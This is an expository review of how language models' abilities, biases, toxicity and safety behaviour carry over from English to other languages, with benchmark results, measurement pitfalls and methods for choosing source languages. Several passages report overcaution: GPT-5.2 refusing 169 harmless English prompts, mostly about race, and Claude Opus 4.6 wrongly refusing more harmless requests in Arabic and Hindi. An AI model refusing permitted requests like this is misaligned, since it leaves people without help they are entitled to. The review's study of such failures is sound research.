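A bias test covers only the prejudices its authors thought of. English bias tests leave out caste, though India and Nepal both have caste hierarchies, with different castes and names. A model could get a perfect score on a Hindi translation of such a test and still repeat insults about a caste. Tests translated from English are also unlikely to check honorifics. In many languages, the right pronoun depends on the relative status of the people involved, so a model could demean a group just by using a less polite form for its members.

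Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on bias in multilingual and non-English models, published up to the end of 2024. Some teams added local categories to their bias tests. A Chinese test includes household registration, which officially ties people to a home district, and a Korean one includes family structure and marital status. Other teams changed or deleted test items. A Korean team replaced rugby with basketball, and the French team dropped stereotypes linking gay people to cooking and the colour pink because they were unfamiliar in France. In workshops with women in rural India, researchers learned that Hindi speakers associated men with curiosity and women with being reserved.

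Such care is not yet the norm, as only 36% of the tests came with an explanation of how their makers had dealt with cultural differences. About 87% of the papers studied sexism. The 2023 survey had argued that nobody could build fairness datasets for every culture, and that methods had to depend less on them. Two years later, researchers had many more tests, but about 70% of the papers did not test any way of reducing bias.

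### The same sentences in English and Swahili

Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 50 unfinished sentences with descriptions of social groups to make 4,900 English prompts in nine categories, such as religion, age and migration status. They machine-translated the prompts into Swahili and had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complete both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each completion contained a stereotype.

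Overall, both models produced stereotypes at almost the same rate in English and Swahili. Stereotypes appeared in 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English completions and 44.8% of its Swahili ones, and in 37.9% and 38.0% of Gemini's. But the gaps were larger in some categories. On race and ethnicity, GPT-5.2's rate was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Gemini's rate was 8.3 points higher in Swahili on race and 9 points higher on age, so it must have been lower in Swahili in other categories.

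The content of a stereotype could also change between languages. Gemini completed "If a woman was successful, people would think" in English with the idea that she was "bossy or difficult", and in Swahili with the idea that she had been lucky or had received help. An audit only in English would have found a bias against successful women but missed the Swahili stereotype.

GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. All the prompts were harmless, so the refusals were errors, and GPT-5.2 performed better in Swahili in this respect. Most of the refusals involved prompts about race and ethnicity. For example, GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person".

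Zhang and colleagues think that particular English words, rather than the meaning of the sentence, trigger the refusals. Their claim that translation quality had no bearing on this result goes too far. Native speakers found many mistakes in the Swahili prompts, including a made-up word for "Sikh", and a bad translation can obscure which group a sentence is about. Still, translation errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 169 to zero.

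The small differences in stereotype rates are less reliable because the judge was less accurate in Swahili. On a separate task, identifying posts about a source of stress, its accuracy was 90.3% in English and 82.3% in Swahili. The 12-point difference on race is harder to attribute to the judge's errors.

Measured bias also depends on the type of test. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, used BBQ and a test of implicit associations in five languages. Of the types of bias tested, age bias was the lowest on BBQ and the highest on the implicit test.

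### Reducing bias with English examples

In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained models on English data only and tested them in up to 20 languages. One dataset had 95,000 sentences, including some that its makers had altered to counter biases about gender, age and race. In nearly every model, ordinary fine-tuning on these sentences reduced bias in other languages on all three bias tests. The effect on age bias was strong in Dutch and Spanish as well as English.

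The training also made the models worse at answering general questions, less varied in their writing and more likely to answer in the wrong language. The tests were mostly translations of American ones, so a better score in Turkish means that the model repeats fewer American stereotypes in Turkish, but it is little evidence that the model repeats fewer Turkish stereotypes.

*Bias Beyond English* (2025) used English Wikipedia text to correct bias in models, then measured the effect in English, Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian. The type of bias, such as gender or religion, influenced the results differently in different languages.

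### Reward models in another language

A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict how good people would find an answer. Developers use its scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher.

When the judgements are comparisons between two answers, A and B, the usual assumption is

probability that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

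If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they match the recorded choices as well as possible.

Collecting those choices is expensive, so Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained in one language could be used to improve a model in another. They used summaries in six languages and conversations in three. In the best cases, people preferred the improved model's answers to the original's in more than 70% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement.

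Reusing a reward model also worked slightly better than translating the human judgements and training a new one. In tests on summaries across 30 language pairs, another language model picked the resulting summaries 58.8% of the time with reuse and 57.5% with translation. English was most often the best source language.

Sometimes a reward model trained in another language even beat one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to give certain words higher scores, and that a language model can exploit this only if it writes in the same language. The evidence for this is weak, because a simple word count explained almost as much of the variation in scores when a reward model judged another language (63%) as when it judged its own (65%).

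These tasks are favourable for transfer because people in different countries probably agree on what makes a good summary. Wu and colleagues note that judgements may differ more on culture-specific tasks.

### Toxicity training in English

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO with 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text.

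They then gave the models about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and collected 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often an automatic scoring tool rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
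| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only small adapters for them. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The models' text also became somewhat less fluent.

Neplenbroek and colleagues confirmed that DPO in English reduces toxicity in other languages, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic English text increased it. As a side effect, Llama 3.1 switched language more often after DPO. In one example, its answer to a German prompt was no longer toxic, but it was also no longer in German. The two Aya models became less toxic without switching language more often, so switching does not fully explain the improvement.

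### Refusals and harmful answers by language

Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to transfer less well across languages than training it not to be toxic. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found limited transfer from English, even to Chinese. Researchers have generally found safeguards to be weaker in low-resource languages.

For widely spoken languages, the differences can now be very small. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results by language. The "safe answers" columns show how often a model avoided helping with harmful requests, and the "refusals" columns how often it wrongly refused harmless ones.

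| Language | Opus 4.6, safe answers | Opus 4.6, refusals | Mythos Preview, safe answers | Mythos Preview, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.37% | 0.39% | 97.64% | 0.03% |
| French | 99.16% | 0.61% | 97.78% | 0.04% |
| Russian | 99.20% | 0.40% | 97.97% | 0.05% |
| Chinese | 99.36% | 0.57% | 97.53% | 0.08% |
| Korean | 99.51% | 0.81% | 98.01% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 99.59% | 1.11% | 98.06% | 0.06% |
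| Arabic | 99.71% | 1.09% | 97.90% | 0.05% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more cautious in every other language than in English. In Arabic and Hindi, it helped with fewer harmful requests than in English but refused nearly three times as many harmless ones. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in Swahili, but the Opus 4.6 results show that English training does not always leave a model too permissive in other languages. In Mythos Preview, the differences between languages had almost disappeared.

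None of the seven languages is low-resource, and Anthropic ran its harder versions of these tests only in English. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers the same seven languages but combines their results, which could hide a weakness in one language. The model gave safe answers 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on Claude.ai.

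### When English training is enough

Transfer is easier if the model represents a harm in the same way in different languages. Li and colleagues found neurons in mGPT that responded to toxic prompts in many languages and made toxic words more likely in several of them. Training in English made these neurons less active, which reduced toxicity in the other languages too.

They also found that toxicity fell more in languages whose sentences the model could match more accurately with their English translations. Neplenbroek and colleagues could replicate this for only some models. In most of the models they tested, the amount of web text in a language was a better predictor of the drop in toxicity, with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in magnitude. They suggest that toxicity fell relatively little in Dutch, despite its close relation to English, because the models had probably seen less Dutch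 in training.

The connection to English seems weaker for low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared models' internal representations of literally translated and culturally adapted prompts. It found correlational evidence that the two sets of representations were similar to each other, but that neither was closely connected to what the models had learned about safety in English.

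Developers may be able to make safety training carry over better between languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) applied safety training to the parts of a model that several languages share. On one test, harmful answers in less-resourced languages fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one case and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on four languages and improved safety in others among the ten it tested. Earlier methods had left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected.

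A shared representation helps only if the English training covers the harm. A model that represents English and Hindi similarly can learn from English examples to avoid death threats in both languages. But the English examples may not include caste-based insults, and even a model fluent in Hindi might not learn to avoid them until someone who knows these insults adds them to the training data.

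## How should transfer be measured, and how far has the gap with English closed?

Researchers mostly judge transfer by comparing test scores, so a flaw in a test can look like a flaw in a model. A model may score lower on a maths test in French because it is worse at maths in French, but also because a translator changed a question or the scoring program misread a correct answer.

### What the tests cover

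*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* audited 51 recent multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets and cover 219 languages. About two thirds of these languages belong to the two lowest classes on Joshi and colleagues' scale. Most low-resource languages have tests for only one to three types of task, compared with a median of 14 for the best-resourced languages. In class 0, translation and simple classification make up more than half of the tests, while tests of coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each.

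Most of the questions were first written in English. If each language version of a dataset counts separately, 56% are translations from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% are partial adaptations. Languages of sub-Saharan Africa have the largest share of original material, because several teams there built datasets from scratch.

Translating a benchmark gives each language the same questions, which makes scores easier to compare. If the Swahili questions were written separately, a lower score might only show that they were harder. The benchmark TyDiQA avoids translation by collecting questions directly in each language, but this makes its scores difficult to compare across languages.

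Translated tests have two built-in flaws. The first is translationese, which lowered scores on XNLI for reasons unrelated to how well the models knew each language. The second is that the content keeps its English framing. MGSM, a widely used set of school maths problems, includes problems in every language about selling duck eggs for dollars at a farmers' market and about distances in miles. A model could answer all of them correctly in Swahili and still do poorly on the problems that Tanzanian pupils bring to it.

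### How translation and scoring can create a gap

MGSM consists of 250 English problems and professional translations into ten languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on it and found large gaps, even in languages with plenty of data. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. This odd result led the team to check the test itself.

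Much of the French gap came from how a script, a common one from the data science website Kaggle, read the answers. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, so it would read "2.000", a common European way to write two thousand, as 2, and "18,00" (eighteen) as 1800. It also failed to match Bengali numerals, which Gemma 3 often used in its answers, with ordinary digits.

Some of the translations were also wrong. In one English problem, "every second glass" costs 60% of the price, but in the German version every additional glass does. Another problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. Not every error mattered. One German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", and most models still interpreted the problem as intended.

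The team fixed the script and corrected the questions, including 22 of the English ones. The table shows the gap with English in percentage points at each stage.

| Model and language | Original test | Numbers read correctly | Questions corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Japanese | 5.6 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion), Bengali | 53.2 | 12.0 | 8.8 |
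| GPT-OSS (20 billion), Swahili | 22.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |

A 1.2-point difference is three questions out of 250. For the strongest models, the gap on this test was almost entirely measurement error. The weaker models still had real gaps, and GPT-OSS had a large one in Swahili.

The corrections to the questions may go slightly too far. When most strong models failed a translated question, the team had Gemini retranslate it, and if models still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the original. This would remove some questions that were correct but harder in the target language. The change to the script doesn't have this problem because it left every question as it was, and it alone removed more than half of GPT-5's French gap.

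### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. *The State and Fate* describes a check that compares a model's results on the original questions with its results on nine paraphrases of each. A model that scores clearly better on the original wording was probably trained on it.

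The check flagged 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 45.5% on MGSM. On five newer knowledge tests, it flagged between 0% and 4.3%. The threshold allows about 5% false alarms, so those low rates could be due to chance.

Contamination can distort the gap in either direction. In a second check, models had to pick out the original question from among reworded versions. They recognised MGSM's English questions 44.0% of the time and its questions in other languages 29.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. If models remember the English answers, the gap would look wider than it is. But in work by Yao and colleagues (2024), cited in the audit, models that had seen a test in English got inflated scores on its translations, which could make transfer look better than it is.

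Neither check is equally reliable in all languages, because both depend on another language model to reword the questions, and that model may do this badly in Amharic. The second check is also sensitive to its prompt. When the researchers changed the name of the test in the prompt, one model's recognition rate on the same 100 English questions shifted by 23 percentage points.

### Automatic judges

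Open-ended answers have no single correct wording, so researchers often have a language model grade them. They usually check such a judge against people with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a model each approve half of the answers at random, they will agree on about 50%. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.3, which is poor.

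*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies with similar results. In one, the average kappa between people and a model was 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. Agreement was especially low in some languages, including Bengali. In another study, the LLM judges' consistency across languages averaged about 0.3.

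A judge can also reward the wrong qualities. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that judges systematically preferred text that had been translated into another language and back over text written by people. A model that writes Swahili with English phrasing might therefore get a better grade than one that writes as Swahili speakers do.

Judges are much more reliable when they are given the correct answer. Bajpai and colleagues gave three models from different companies the question, the response and the correct answer, and took a majority vote. On questions whose answer was a year, the vote matched an exact comparison more than 99.9% of the time. Years are the easiest case, but the result suggests that judges can be trusted much more to check a fact than to rate an essay.

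The instructions to the judge matter too. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) found that the grading prompt of an English benchmark contained only English examples, so the judge could reject a correct message for being in another language. With adapted prompts and a different judge, kappa on the answers that needed a judge ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Mandarin. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both the judge and the prompting strategy separately in every language.

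### Why accuracy and the gap both mislead

Even with a perfect test, researchers must decide how to calculate transfer from the scores. Bajpai and colleagues argue that the two obvious measures, accuracy in the target language and the gap with the source language, don't separate transfer from general ability.

Their argument starts from single questions. Let S be the share of attempts at a question that a model gets right in the source language, and T the share it gets right in the target language. E[T | S = s] is then the average of T over the questions where S equals s. The average accuracy in the target language is

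target accuracy = ∫ E[T | S = s] × p(s) ds

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Here p(s) describes how many questions the model finds easy or hard in the source language. Only the first factor is about transfer. If a model simply gets better at maths, p(s) shifts towards 1 and target accuracy rises, even if the model carries over no more of its ability than before. The gap has the same problem:

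gap = ∫ (s − E[T | S = s]) × p(s) ds

Suppose models A and B both succeed in Swahili 80% as often as in English on every question, so that E[T | S = s] = 0.8s. They differ only in that B is better at the task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 40% | 90% |
| Swahili accuracy | 32% | 72% |
| Gap | 8 points | 18 points |
| Share of English ability carried over | 80% | 80% |

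Transfer is the same in A and B, although it looks much better in B when measured by Swahili accuracy and much worse when measured by the gap with English.

The Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score removes p(s) by giving every value of s equal weight:

HAT = 2 × ∫ E[T | S = s] ds

For both models, this is 2 × 0.8 × ½, or 0.8. The integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½, so the factor of 2 gives a model with perfect transfer a score of 1.

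The transfer score used with ECLeKTic, which counts only questions that the model got right in the source language, doesn't solve the problem. A model with perfect transfer whose values of S are spread evenly between 0 and 1 would still score only about 67%, because on uncertain questions it would sometimes succeed in one language and fail in the other by luck.

### Calculating a HAT score

To estimate the score, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a straight line through zero. The HAT score is the slope of that line:

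HAT = sum of (s × t) ÷ sum of s²

where s and t are the measured success rates for each question. If a model's success rates on three questions are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 in English and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 in Swahili, the score is 1.12 ÷ 1.40, or 0.8.

The adjustment matters for real models. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of 588 academic multiple-choice questions in 29 languages, the gap between English and the other languages was 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 6.4 for the largest. The smallest model's gap was small mainly because it did badly in every language. It scored about 17% in English and 14% in the other languages, while guessing would score around 10%. The HAT score rose from 0.58 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest.

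The HAT score has weaknesses. Asking every question ten times takes a lot of compute. Random error in the measured English success rates also tends to flatten the line, which could make weak models look worse at transfer than they are. However, one small model's score hardly changed when the team used 5, 10 or 20 attempts. When a model gets nearly everything right in English, the score is almost the same as target accuracy divided by source accuracy, so the repeated attempts add little. And because the score compares the same question in two languages, mistranslation and contamination can still distort it.

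For comparing languages within one model, ordinary accuracy is enough, because the model's English ability is the same in every comparison.

### Has transfer improved?

Bajpai and colleagues calculated HAT scores for twenty models on the corrected MGSM, MMLU-ProX-Lite and ECLeKTic, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Across the models, target accuracy followed source accuracy very closely, so a model that is better in the source language is usually better in the target languages too.

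To look for progress, they divided the models into an older and a newer group. Their main method started from the date at which each model's training data ended, with January 2025 as the dividing line. It then moved newer models into the older group wherever that made the two groups fit two straight lines better. They also tried dividing the models strictly by date. These are the median HAT scores:

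| Test | Fitted groups, older | Fitted groups, newer | By date, older | By date, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected MGSM (maths) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (academic questions) | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| ECLeKTic (factual recall) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

(The fitted figures for ECLeKTic come from a repeat of the analysis on questions that the team had set aside.)

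The paper's main conclusion is that transfer has nearly reached its limit in maths and academic questions but has stalled in factual recall. The finding on maths and academic questions holds under both methods, but the finding on recall depends on how the models are grouped. The fitted method can place a newer model in the older group if it did not improve, as happened on MMLU-ProX-Lite with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the most recent models in the study. The strict split by date shows that recall improved by about ten points, so progress is slower but has not stopped.

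In both splits, the older and newer groups also differ in the type of model, not just the date. All eight models in the older group are open, and several are very small, while the newer group includes commercial Gemini and Claude models. Comparing similar models within one family gives smaller gains. From the largest Gemma 3 to the largest Gemma 4, the score rose from 0.95 to 0.98 in maths, from 0.77 to 0.85 on academic questions and from 0.64 to 0.69 in recall. The recall gain is within the margin of error. Transfer has probably improved on all three tests, but by less than the medians suggest.

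Part of the improvement comes from models that reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 0.60 on ECLeKTic with reasoning turned off and 0.82 with it turned on. On academic questions, the score rose from 0.89 to 0.98. Almost all of the reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, though there was no sign of the model translating whole questions first. The model wrote up to 15% more when the question was not in the source language, so some of the gap in accuracy has become a small gap in output length.

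Script explains much of the remaining gap in factual recall. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 79.1 out of 100 between languages with the same script and 61.7 between languages with different scripts. In maths the two averages were 89.6 and 89.1, and on academic questions pairs with different scripts scored slightly higher. This fits the evidence that models have trouble matching names across scripts. A maths problem contains the information needed to solve it, so the model doesn't have to connect the Hindi spelling of a name with the German one.

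### Longer tasks

The gaps are smallest on tests that require one answer at a time. In longer tasks, small differences compound. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time in English and 98% in Thai, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time in English and 82% in Thai.

Caciolai and colleagues tested this with agents that operate a simulated phone to do tasks such as finding calendar events and sending messages. They translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

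| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35 billion) | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds makes the top model, Claude, look more consistent across languages than a user would find it. Its gap with English was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. Claude could usually solve a task in another language within three attempts, but less reliably than in English.

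The translations caused some of these failures. One task asked for events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles, and Claude failed every attempt in those languages after succeeding every time in English. The team used another model to trace the cause of Claude's extra failures. People who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 91% of them. The team attributes 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation and 10% to the grading, so the agent seems to account for roughly eight of the 14 points on a single attempt.

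It is sometimes hard to tell whether the agent or the translator caused an error. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian nouns usually don't show whether they are singular or plural. An English instruction to reply to "the message" clearly refers to one message, but its Chinese translation could mean one or several, and an agent that replies to too many fails the task. Such mistakes fit the overall pattern, in which agents working outside English more often took the wrong number of actions or wrote an unacceptable reply, but hardly more often miscounted or chose the wrong category.

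Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that the gap "does not close with model scale". Across four Qwen 3.5 models, it grew from 8.1 points in the smallest to 12.7 in the largest. But as with models A and B, a wider gap in points doesn't necessarily mean weaker transfer. By a rough calculation from the published averages, success in the other languages was about 55% of success in English for the smallest model and 60% for the largest. Larger models therefore seem to transfer at least as well as smaller ones, but not much better.

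*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 699 agent tasks, including planning trips, shopping and dealing with customers, in 23 languages. Its high-resource group includes English, and its low-resource group includes Burmese, Kazakh, Khmer and Tamil. The last column compares the number of tokens the models had to read in low-resource languages and in English, on one of the four sets of tasks.

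| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Tokens read, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 2.06 times |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 1.80 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 1.90 times |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 1.69 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 1.92 times |

Those tasks took about the same number of turns in all languages, so the extra tokens came mostly from the text itself. On shopping tasks, the models also took 1.14 to 1.71 times as many turns in low-resource languages. Kuang and colleagues suggest that catalogue searches failed more often in those languages and the agents had to try again. In a sample of failed runs, agents misused a tool or got stuck in a loop more often in Thai and Tamil than in English.

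Translating an agent test is difficult because a product name in the user's request has to match the name in the shop's database. Translating each piece of text separately into Chinese caused mismatches like this in 20% of a sample of tasks. The team's full method, with several rounds of checking, reduced that to 2.5%. Translations into low-resource languages still got lower quality ratings, though a language model rated those, while people rated the high-resource ones. Some of the drop in the table may therefore be due to the translations.

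Two smaller tests had similar results. In *LoWAgent* (2026), agents used websites in five low-resource languages. Performance fell furthest in Amharic for most models, and it fell more for open models than for commercial ones. *SEATauBench* (2026) changed the language of the descriptions of an agent's tools. Average success was 0.68 with all the descriptions in English and 0.55 with a mixture of five languages. Most of the drop occurred when a second language was added.

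Newer models have come out since these tests, so the scores will soon be out of date. The gap with English may last longer, since the strongest agents still had gaps of about nine points in 2026, after their gaps in school maths had disappeared.

### Well-tested languages and the rest

In languages such as French, Hindi and Japanese, developers can now expect the best models to solve school maths about as well as in English, and to answer academic questions nearly as well. A remaining difference of a point or two is due more to the test than to the model. Tests of factual recall without a search tool and of tasks with many steps are more useful, because models still differ on them. Preferably, these tests include several attempts at each question or task, so that unreliable behaviour shows up.

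An average can still hide poor performance in one language. The scores for MMLU-ProX-Lite combine 28 languages besides English, from Spanish to Wolof. On the corrected MGSM, GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters scored 81% in Swahili and at least 94% in every other language. Differences between models can be even larger in less-tested languages, as the experiments in Kazakh and Mongolian showed.

There is very little evidence on how well models perform in languages outside the well-tested group. The 219 languages in the audit are about 3% of the world's 7,000. Belebele, a reading test, covers 122 language varieties with 900 questions each, and *MultiWikiQA* (2025) extends reading comprehension tests to more than 300 languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025) combines existing tests to track models in as many languages as possible, with a focus on low-resource ones. These projects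 can show that a model can't read a language at all, but not whether it gives sound medical advice in that language.

Developers' own reports are often incomplete. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026. About a third included no multilingual test results, 87% included no check for contamination, and only four included safety results in several languages.

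A claim that a system supports a language is also weak evidence of how well it works. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* cites Meta's speech recognition, which officially covers 1,600 languages, and argues that such figures have not meant reliable service in local communities. It mentions many reports of failures, including mistranslated farming and medical advice.

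Results from tested languages probably overstate how well models work in untested ones. Researchers can build a test only where they can find text, translators or native speakers, and a language that lacks these is likely to have little training data too. Before relying on a model in such a language, a developer would need speakers to write realistic questions and mark the model's answers. Even a hundred questions would reveal a serious failure, though not a difference of a few percentage points.

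## When is English the wrong source, and when does a language need its own data?

English is the usual source language for transfer, but not always the best one. A developer whose model does badly in a language can look for a better source or pay speakers to produce data in the language itself.

### Comparing languages

People looking for a better source than English usually start with languages that resemble the target. Two languages can be similar in family (descent from a common ancestor), structure, script or vocabulary, and may share one of these without the others. Hindi and Urdu, for example, are closely related but use different scripts. English and Finnish use the same alphabet but differ in family, structure and most of their vocabulary.

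The standard reference is URIEL, a database that combines linguistic atlases, family trees and locations. According to Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024), in *URIEL+*, it describes 7,970 languages and has ready-made distances for 4,005. A tool called lang2vec gives access to each language's description as a list of numbers. The distance between two such lists, a and b, is often

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

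Suppose the lists recorded only whether verbs come before objects, whether adjectives usually come before nouns, and whether the language has prepositions. English would be (1, 1, 1), French (1, 0, 1) and Turkish (0, 1, 0). The distance from English would be 0.18 for French and 0.42 for Turkish.

Many entries in URIEL are missing. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) points out that these gaps affect how meaningful its distances between languages are, and the gaps are likely to be worst for the least documented languages. The updated version, URIEL+, adds structural information for 2,898 languages.

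### How LangRank works

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built LangRank to combine several measures. For translation into English, they trained models on 2,862 pairs of source and target languages and recorded the scores. They described each pair by six URIEL distances and by features of the datasets, such as their sizes and

word overlap = words found in both ÷ (different words in one + different words in the other)

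They then trained decision trees to rank the source languages for each target. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the family distance is below 0.4. For a new target, a developer only has to calculate the features and try the few top-ranked sources.

Lin and colleagues scored each method's top three suggestions from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the source languages that worked best. LangRank scored 51.1 for translation and 65.0 for parsing, while the best single measure scored 29.2 and 52.3. With URIEL distances alone, LangRank scored 32.6 and 59.6, so it can help choose a source before anyone has collected data.

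Some of the best sources were unexpected, such as Hungarian and Turkish for translating Bengali. LangRank found both, whereas choosing by geographic distance gave Burmese, Hindi and Marathi, which ranked 27th or lower. But LangRank failed on Telugu in a task that links names to encyclopedia entries, where it selected Amharic, Oromo and Malay although Hindi, Punjabi and Marathi were best. Its training data for that task covered very few target languages, none of them similar to Telugu.

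### German, Russian or a close relative instead of English

In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) looked for the best single source language for a system that has to serve many languages. They fine-tuned two multilingual models, multilingual BERT and mT5, on each of XNLI's 15 languages. On average, German beat English by about two points with both models, and Russian beat it by 1.6 points with multilingual BERT and 2.5 with mT5.

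The German and Russian training sets were machine translations of the English one. Artetxe and colleagues showed that training on translated text raises XNLI scores whatever the language, so translation may explain much of this lead. Turc and colleagues found that human translations gave similar results, but these were still translations, while the English was original. In question answering, training on Russian scored 2.8 points higher than training on English with multilingual BERT, but 4.2 points lower with mT5.

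*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence against using English as the source. The team had native speakers label the names of people, places and organisations in news text in 20 African languages. They then fine-tuned a multilingual model on each of 42 languages in turn, using human-labelled datasets. The table gives F-scores.

| Target | English as source | Best source | Target's own data |
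|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 24.5 | 83.7 (Zulu) | 90.8 |
| Shona | 37.1 | 77.5 (Zulu) | 96.0 |
| Yoruba | 40.4 | 50.3 (Hausa) | 88.3 |
| Wolof | 44.8 | 62.0 (Fon) | 85.2 |
| Swahili | 87.9 | 88.7 (German) | 94.6 |
| Average of 20 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 87.3 |

Capitalisation is one likely reason for the very low scores in Xhosa and Shona. Both languages, like Zulu, put the capital letter after a prefix, as in "isiXhosa", whereas the model's English training data has it at the start of the word.

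A developer would not know the best source language in advance. LangRank's first choices averaged 64.2, achieving about half of the possible gain over English. For Shona it chose Swahili, which scored 32.4, worse than English. Training on the two best sources together raised the average to 73.1.

Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, compared ways of choosing a source on ten tasks. They calculated

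loss = 100 × (best source's score − chosen source's score) ÷ best source's score

One method averages six distances: structure, family, geography, script, basic vocabulary and the size of each language's Wikipedia. Another trains a ranker like LangRank on earlier results for the same task. These are the losses with XLM-R:

| Task | Target languages | Always English | Averaged distances | Trained ranker |
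|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics (SIB-200) | 185 | 13.0 | 27.9 | 24.9 |
| Topics (Taxi1500) | 762 | 44.9 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Parts of speech | 147 | 24.8 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| Names (WikiANN) | 144 | 21.8 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Parsing | 147 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 23.8 |

English was the best choice on one topic classification test and a poor choice on the other, so the type of task does not reliably show whether English is a good source. Across tasks, the loss from always using English was 20 points larger for low-resource targets than for high-resource ones with XLM-R, and 32 points larger with mT5. With the ranker, this difference disappeared. But for languages with a moderate amount of data, using English gave the lowest losses of any method.

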